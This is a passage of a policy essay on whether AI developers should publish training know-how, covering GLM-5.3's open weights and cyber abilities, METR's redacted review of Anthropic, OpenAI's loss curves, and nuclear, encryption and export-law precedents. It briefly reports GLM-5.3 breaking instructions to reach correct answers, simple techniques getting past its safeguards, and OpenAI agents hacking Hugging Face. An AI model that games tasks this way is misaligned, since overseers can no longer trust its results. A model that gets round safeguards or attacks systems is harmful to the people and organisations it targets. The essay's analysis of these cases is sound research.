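The most heated recent argument about misuse concerns the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced the model in mid-August 2026 and gave selected partners access before releasing the weights later that month. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

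Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also help defenders.

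Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours caution about open weights, so its judgement is not neutral. But other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security firm Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. Irregular also saw it break instructions, so a high score doesn't always mean that it solved the task as intended. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which the model scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 such tasks on one timed test while Mythos 5 completed 247.

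In early October, Lambert replied that the warnings had been exaggerated. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Then came "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs. He argues that an attack takes more than a flaw, and gives the example of a web page Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The page could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit it.

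The rise in disclosures is poor evidence for either side, because it may mean that defenders are finding more flaws before criminals do. Z.ai says it has documented 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview. Saxe had argued in July that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check their software before they release it.

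When OpenAI's agents hacked it in July, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the safety filters of closed models. *When guardrails go wrong* treats this as a clear example of openness making defence easier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, stresses the time that defenders gain when only selected users have the strongest closed models. GLM-5.3 shortened that time.

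None of this shows what would have happened if Z.ai had published a full account of its training but kept the weights private. The testers measured what people can do with a working model. With only a description, they would have had to pay for chips, gather data and complete a successful training run before they had anything to test. Anthropic's main complaint, a lack of safeguards, is about the model and would not apply to a paper on training methods.

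A fair test of whether a public explanation of training makes misuse easier would give several teams the same budget and downloadable models, let only some teams read the explanation, and compare what they built. Nobody appears to have done this. The closest experiment is TrainExplorer's, which involved no misuse and found that agents did better at post-training when they planned with a library of papers.

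### Narrow techniques and falling costs

GLM-5.3 is also a reason to worry about some public explanations of training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. It more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of turning security flaws into attacks. Z.ai announced it only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so a short period of post-training can greatly increase a dangerous ability without anyone repeating the expensive pretraining.

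Someone who reads a good account of pretraining still needs at least $9 million for chips. Someone with a precise account of how to train an existing model for one harmful purpose, including the practice tasks and scoring programs, would need much less. Open-weight releases provide the pretrained model for free, so each new one makes such an account more useful and an account of pretraining less useful. Technical reports rarely give that much detail, and Microsoft's left out the practice environments themselves.

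Narrow techniques may be difficult to separate from general ones, though. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model card calls the ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected as post-training expanded. These accounts can both be true. To the extent that hacking skill is a by-product of learning to program, an ordinary paper about training coding agents also unintentionally explains how to train a model to hack better.

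Cost is the other serious argument for caution. Mertens and colleagues note that cheaper, more efficient models lower costs for malicious actors too, though not necessarily for the most advanced technology. Published methods contribute to the fall. Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that public recipes and public data together made training about 1.9 times as efficient each year. If that continued, the $17.5 million run would cost

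$17.5 million ÷ 1.9³ ≈ $2.6 million

after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for the field as a whole, it would cost about $80,000. A price like that would bring the run within reach of many more criminal groups and some individuals.

By then, however, models of that quality would have been free to download for years, unless developers had stopped releasing weights. The low marginal risk of explanations therefore depends partly on the open-weight releases that worry Anthropic. If those releases stopped tomorrow, the weights already in circulation would still be available, but the public recipe would gradually become the cheapest way to get anything better. Someone who wants to restrict weights therefore can't consistently dismiss the risk of explanations by saying that people can always download a model.

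Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to publication, because it ignores how small disclosures add up. Every laboratory can say that its paper adds little to what is already public, or that a rival will publish the same thing next month. Each may be right, but together their papers form a nearly complete recipe that nobody can withdraw. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this excuse and have researchers ask what they would choose if the whole field had to follow the same rule. That is a sensible way to deal with accumulation, but it increases both the potential benefits and the potential harms of the choice, because a field-wide rule of silence would also stop defenders and honest developers from learning from one another.

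### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the argument over GPT-2, when many researchers defended openness by analogy with computer security. People who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker, wait a few weeks and then publish it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, the maker can usually write a complete fix, and automatic updates can deliver the fix to users. Under those conditions, publication mostly helps defence.

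These conditions often fail elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects machine-made speech or text may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, though they don't weigh the other benefits of science.

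Their argument supports different answers for different kinds of misuse. Fraud and propaganda exploit social habits, and defending against them is slow and costly. Hacking with a language model exploits software, so the old case for publication partly applies, since programmers can fix the flaws the model finds. How well this works depends on how quickly they can fix them, and the people who respond to attacks were reportedly strained during Black October.

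Publishing a general training recipe looks fairly safe on the attackers' side of the framework, because the recipe is far from enough for misuse by itself and the strongest groups could find much of it independently. On the defenders' side, its value depends on whether knowing how developers train models helps anyone make them safer. The clearest example of such help is research on filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data.

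Most safety training comes late and teaches a model to refuse. Dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, so further training can bring it out. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data without documents relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

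The protection has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a group with more data and patience could train for longer. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every tampering attempt.

Still, filtering is a good example of know-how worth publishing. Only developers that pretrain their own models can use the method, and relatively few organisations do that at scale, so publishing it can reach most of the developers who could use it. An attacker learns little from the general procedure. The filter itself is riskier to release, because software that recognises dangerous documents could also help someone find them. A developer can publish the procedure and its results while keeping the filter and the rejected documents private.

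Filtering can't change weights that are already public, and a developer that doesn't care about misuse won't bother with it. It also works better for rare, specialised knowledge than for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. A developer that removed enough code to prevent another GLM-5.3 would probably ruin its model for ordinary programming.

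## What does secrecy gain for developers, and what does it cost others?

A general account of training seems to add little to the danger of misuse, so developers need other reasons to keep theirs private, the most obvious being money. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in December 2026 that information the company had withheld about its research was "highly commercially sensitive". Patents give AI companies little protection, and a method that halves the cost of training is as useful to a rival as to its inventor. While the method stays private, the inventor can sell a better model or spend less on chips.

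Developers also argue that a lead gives them time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead can test a model for an extra month, or let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But if its lead is only a week, it may lose customers by waiting. This argument is reasonable, though it depends on the company choosing to use its lead that way. Defenders got a head start with Mythos Preview because Anthropic controlled the weights, which it would have done even if it had published the training recipe.

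Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy on grounds of national advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He wanted American laboratories to protect both their weights and their "algorithmic secrets". He thought stolen weights would matter most once models could do AI research and a thief could put many copies to work at once. He thought the secrets mattered already, because the laboratories were inventing the methods that might lead to human-level AI, and that failing to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. By his account, thousands of employees had access to the most important ideas with hardly any vetting, and some chatted about their work at parties in San Francisco.

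Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms made training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. If a country kept every new method to itself for t years, and nobody else discovered anything in the meantime, its advantage would be

10^(0.5 × t).

Two years of perfect secrecy would give a developer the same advantage as ten times the computing power. But DeepSeek published R1 only 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. At the same rate, a 130-day lead is equivalent to about 1.5 times the computing power, which a rival could match by renting 50% more chips. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the laboratories had ignored his advice on security, but better security at OpenAI wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its group-scoring method, which it did months before o1 appeared.

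He also explained why companies wouldn't fix the problem by themselves. Security that slows research by 10 per cent hurts a company if its competitors don't accept the same slowdown. But he argued that the country would clearly be better off doing research slightly more slowly than having all of it stolen.

This argument doesn't justify all the secrecy that companies practise. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, American laboratories could share their methods with one another and still keep them from outsiders, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to eventually bring them into a single project. A company that hides a method from a competitor in the same city is mainly protecting its own competitive position.

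### Protecting weights and protecting ideas

Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard work on guarding weights, in May 2024. They identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. Their advice included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access and limiting how data can leave. They judged that the highest level was not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

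Some of this works because weights are bulky. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the only way out of the building carries one megabyte a second, copying the model takes

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2 million seconds,

or about 23 days, and somebody may notice. The same connection could carry a description of a new training method in less than a second, and so could a conversation over lunch.

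Staff can also use weights without holding a copy, by sending requests to a guarded machine, but they can't improve a method that they aren't allowed to know. Protecting know-how as strictly as weights would therefore mean dividing researchers into groups that don't share findings, which could harm their work. Microsoft, for example, chose the final learning rate for pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 because of results that appeared only after reinforcement learning. If its researchers had been divided this way, the people running pretraining might never have heard about those results.

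Aschenbrenner's advice is easier to follow for a few important discoveries than for know-how in general. A laboratory can restrict a new method to a few dozen people for some months, but it can hardly restrict everything that hundreds of engineers learn while keeping a cluster running.

### The case for openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before frontier models were a business. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because each has different effects. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. Sharing an existing idea takes almost no resources, so keeping it private denies others the benefit without saving society anything.

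Duplicated research can waste a lot of money. Microsoft's two big runs with different data mixtures cost an estimated $7 million to $31 million. If Microsoft had kept the result secret and ten other developers had needed similar runs to learn the same thing, they would have spent $70 million to $310 million between them. But secrecy also encourages research, since a company that can't keep any advantage from its findings has less reason to pay for them. Bostrom took that seriously, though he noted that companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want recognition.

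Bostrom's view of openness in the long term is much less favourable. If everyone has the same code and science, the race to build advanced AI becomes closer, and the leader may be unable to take any precaution that causes delay or makes the model less capable without losing its lead. Openness may also speed up progress. That could benefit people alive today, who might otherwise die before the benefits arrive, while future generations would care more about the technology being safe than about it coming a decade sooner. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good for both groups.

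The close race he feared has arrived despite the secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their models, yet each has rivals close behind. The race might be even closer without secrecy, but secrecy hasn't given any of them the comfortable lead that the safety argument requires.

In his Harvard lecture, Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, credited openness with much of the progress in AI and argued that more of it would help both safety and long-term innovation. He also thinks the United States is losing influence over the scientific community because American companies keep their work closed. His concern is that researchers elsewhere build on whatever they can get, which is now often Chinese. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead, but he argues nearly the reverse because he focuses on what China learns from American laboratories.

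Lambert's other argument is about power. He asks how anyone could trust one group to govern such a technology safely, and how existing social structures could survive if a few people held powerful AI systems. Published weights ease part of this worry, because people can keep using a model even if its developer later withdraws it or changes the terms. Published recipes do less for most people, who could never pay for the training. They matter more to scientists, who may need to see a model's data to learn why it behaves as it does, and to governments or companies that could train a replacement if others stopped releasing weights.

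Supporters of openness have interests too. Lambert lists investors who want to protect the companies in their portfolios, and large companies that profit when products used alongside their own become cheap. He says that working on open models was also a way for him to stand out, since he wasn't an AI insider when he started.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside review of Anthropic in 2026 tested both sides of the argument in practice. From 12 August to 29 October, a team from METR worked at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models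 for free during the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the following year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

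Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

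The unredacted numbers give an idea of how much the missing evidence matters. METR's main analysis of test scores put Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The range runs from almost no change to Anthropic making almost three years of its former progress in one. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that nobody else can read. Readers who trust METR's judgement learn something important from that estimate, but others have only a range too wide to be much use.

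An earlier document shows what the public can miss without such a review. Brinsa recounts that in August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though less than twofold. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but sounded much more certain than Anthropic was.

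The difference mattered because the report was about risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic can point out that it gave METR access and let it publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. Its fear of helping rivals is also plausible. A list of bottlenecks and intermediate measures would show competitors which problems to work on, and OpenAI's brief announcement of o1 may have been enough to show several laboratories the right approach. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories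 how to progress faster.

The same reasoning does less to explain why Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped it midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A rival could learn something about the company's spending from the result, but very little about how to train a model.

METR admits that it also has reasons to be careful about what it criticises, because companies could refuse it access in future. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. None of this shows that METR softened its conclusions, but outsiders can't examine the evidence to check for bias, as they normally would.

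Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies withheld information important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference. Reviewers can describe how a company monitors its agents without discussing how it trains them, but the speed of research is closely tied to the methods that produce it.

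Anthropic had faced this difficulty before. When it released Mythos Preview, it wrote that people, not AI, had made the advances behind the model's sudden gains. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of those gains, Anthropic based this claim on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the advance itself was sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

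### Parliament's request and Anthropic's refusal

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's safety report and the basis for each redaction. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee would accept the missing material in another form. The committee had been running an inquiry into AI safety since September and had already questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

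White refused on 4 December, the last day of the deadline. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She did not address the redactions individually, but said that all the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She conceded the central objection, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

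Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that his committee "must have access to evidence" to judge the risks to the country and its constituents. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason is a strong one for not publishing but a much weaker one for refusing a confidential reading, because Members of Parliament don't train language models. Each additional reader could still leak something, and other legislatures might ask for the same access, so a company that followed RAND's advice about weights would want few readers. Supervised reading in a room at Anthropic's London office, which neither letter of 4 December suggested, would remove much of that risk.

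White's letter also mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on companies to "pace the frontier", and that he wants a legal limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to withhold estimates of its algorithmic progress, but an outside authority would need to see such estimates to enforce the limit.

### The published loss curves

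OpenAI had meanwhile released some internal measurements that it could have kept private. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each next token, measured here on text it has not seen before. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

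The first three figures in the table and the range that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative abilities come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The figure for the unreleased model comes from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, with natural logarithms |
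|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Level at which groundbreaking results in mathematics began | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Range expected to bring further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

The fall has become much steeper. In a two-part line that Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted to the data, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in

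(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. A rate based on less than a year of models may well not last. Pachocki himself wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

The curve doesn't show the models' size, training compute or data, or the methods that improved them. A competitor can see that OpenAI found something valuable in early 2026, but not what it was. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so other developers can't measure their models on it, and they can't easily tell whether OpenAI's models have become better at predicting text in general or mainly at predicting OpenAI's kind of code.

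Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning to which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. A developer could keep its loss curve flat for a year and still release far more capable models.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the urgency of agreeing on safety measures across the industry outweighed this. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Developers can't discuss such limits without some idea of where each of them stands.

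Others welcomed the disclosure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "great and rare transparency". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself. He also quoted the commentator Tenobrus, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but preferred it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI may also have gained from the disclosure, since a steeply improving curve is good advertising to customers and investors.

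Kaplan answered "in kind" on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, in the article that also gave a ceiling for the training compute of most of the company's 2026 models. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers might rely more on reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety problems, or use the wait to find better ways to train. Either would let them advance quickly again once the limit was lifted.

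Kaplan published the curve on the day White turned down the committee. Anthropic was evidently willing to tell everyone, including OpenAI, how well its models predict text, but not to tell a few members of Parliament what METR had seen. The two decisions can be consistent if the redacted evidence would help a rival much more than the curve does, which only Anthropic and METR can judge.

### Telling competitors and telling overseers

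A company can often tell overseers what they need to know without helping competitors. Competitors want to know how to train the model, including the data mixture, the settings, the order of the stages, and the experiments that failed. Overseers mostly want to know what the company has trained, how capable it is, how quickly the next model will follow, and how much of the work AI is doing. OpenAI's loss curve informs overseers without helping competitors fairly well, as would the division of computing power between capabilities and safety that METR had planned to check.

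But the two kinds of information overlap. An estimate of algorithmic progress contains no instructions, but rivals can learn from a high one that a large improvement exists and is worth looking for. Overseers also sometimes need to know how a gain came about. METR could hardly forecast Anthropic's progress without studying its bottlenecks, and nobody could confirm that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without learning something about those advances. In such cases, the company has to decide who may see the information as well as what to disclose. Anthropic did this when it gave METR access, and Byrne asks it to do so again in the second letter.

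Publishing results may do harm even if they reveal no methods. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. The teams in the model act separately and can't make binding agreements. Pachocki is betting that real developers can agree on limits, in which case the same information would help them slow down. If they can't, the curves only show each developer how fast it must move to compete.

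Such an agreement would also need better evidence than the curves. Each company chose its own test text and decided which models to include, and either could leave its strongest model off the chart. An independent body could measure every developer's models on the same sealed text and publish only the scores. Rivals would learn about as much as they do now, and overseers would no longer have to rely on the companies' own measurements.

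## Can law or professional norms restrict training know-how?

Companies have so far decided which training know-how to keep private, but a government worried about the spread of powerful models might want to make that decision itself. The United States has tried to restrict technical knowledge before, most seriously with nuclear weapons and encryption. In both cases, capable outsiders worked out or published much of what officials wanted to protect.

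### Nuclear weapons

In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how easily a small country could design a nuclear weapon. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. By April 1967, after three person-years of work, they had designed an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until a chain reaction starts. The declassified summary of this Nth Country Experiment is heavily redacted, but the laboratory's experts apparently thought the design was credible.

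The students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 were as inexperienced as the physicists, but they built a working model, while the physicists produced only a design. To build the bomb, a country would also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few plants make and governments guard closely. By contrast, someone with a training recipe can rent chips from an ordinary cloud company, test it on a tiny model the same afternoon and, if the full run succeeds, sell the result.

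In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, an activist, had compiled it from public sources. The Department of Energy argued that his sources made no difference, because US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying censorship. Judge Robert Warren decided that the hydrogen bomb article was different and temporarily banned it. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, so no appeals court ruled on the ban.

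A government would have a weaker case for banning a paper on language models. No American statute makes training methods secret as soon as they are devised, and the harm from a paper on data filtering is far less direct than the harm from a bomb design. The ban would also have to cover many more people than in 1979, when one letter to a newspaper was enough to defeat the government. Dozens of companies and universities now publish work on training.

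A published design may still leave out much of what a builder needs. The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the project's physicists had underestimated. The physicists had expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy.

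MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude from this history that if designing stops and the last designers have no successors to teach, nuclear weapons will in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to following instructions. Their definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, allows that some of it can perhaps never be written down. The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute their argument, since nobody tried to build the physicists' bomb. A country would also need more than tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project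 among the other requirements.

Training a language model also takes tacit knowledge, such as the judgement the Olmo 3 team used to choose learning rates. But tacit knowledge fades only if people stop using it. Bomb designers worked for a few governments, which could stop hiring them, whereas engineers who train language models work for companies with paying customers and teach new colleagues every month. These engineers also write down more of what they know. Anyone who reads Hugging Face's account of its random-seed mistake, for example, can avoid an error that people previously had to discover through experience.

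An international halt is the most plausible way to make the know-how fade. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. No government has adopted their plan. Even under such a treaty, engineers would maintain and adapt existing systems, and so keep many of the same skills. The weights, published papers and code would also still exist.

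### Encryption

Encryption is a closer comparison, because businesses wanted it and universities taught it. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might violate export rules. By the early 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence before publishing his own program online.

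Bernstein sued, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court agreed in 2000 in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor whose course on computer law was affected by the export rules. Neither case created an absolute right to publish. The court in Junger's case accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, and Bernstein's victory on appeal never became final because the government relaxed its rules before the court could rehear the case.

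In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). A ban on publishing encryption research might have left the flaw for an enemy to find.

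Commercial demand, foreign competitors and the ease of copying all worked against the encryption controls, and all three apply to training know-how. The largest difference is that anyone who copied Bernstein's program could encrypt a message on an ordinary computer straight away, while someone who reads an account of how to train a model still has to pay for the training run. In this respect, a published encryption program is more like a model's weights than like an account of training. This difference weakens the case for restricting such accounts. The free-speech argument against restriction is also stronger, because a technical report is plainly speech, whereas the courts had to decide whether working code counted as speech at all.

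### Export rules

The main American rules on sharing commercial technology with foreigners are the Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They generally don't cover published information. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as through a library, an open conference or a public website. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, as long as they intend to make it public if the journal accepts it. Microsoft therefore needed no export licence to put its report on MAI-Thinking-1 online, where anyone in China can read it.

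Export controls still apply to two kinds of published material. One is some encryption software, under rules left over from the 1990s. The other is files for making guns, if someone has posted them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer. Such a file lets a machine make a gun part for an unskilled owner. Articles explaining how to make the part are exempt. The Commerce Department could in principle write a similar exception for AI, which by the same logic would cover files that people can simply run but not explanations.

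BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also exempts unpublished results if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Results that a company decides to keep to itself can come under the export rules. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* distinguish fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, and most of the work at a closed laboratory falls into the latter two categories.

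Suppose an engineer in San Francisco finds a better way to lower the learning rate during training. She can explain it to a Chinese colleague without a licence if she is free to publish it and intends to. But if her employer decides to keep it secret, the same explanation may count as an export to China, even if both of them work in the same office. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* calls this a "deemed export". CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* includes spoken exchanges among the ways to release technology, so a conversation is enough. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, whatever their origin.

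So export law restricts know-how only until it is published. This helps a government stop private transfers to a foreign rival, but does little to stop a developer who wants to publish. It also gives companies a small incentive to publish, because a published method needs no licence.

A deemed export needs a licence only if the technology is controlled for the recipient's country, and no entry on the control list appears to cover general methods of training language models. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that added an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the next administration dropped the rule. Training know-how could still fit the general definition of "technology", which includes intangible information needed to develop, produce or use an item, but Commerce would first have to identify the item it wanted to control.

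Another provision may require Americans to get a licence for any work that could help train a model for a company based in China or certain other countries (BIS, 2025). It applies only if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It is one of the few rules that can restrict the sharing of tacit knowledge, because it covers an engineer's help even if no document changes hands. It doesn't cover an American who helps a Chinese company train a shopping assistant, although training a military model would take much of the same skill.

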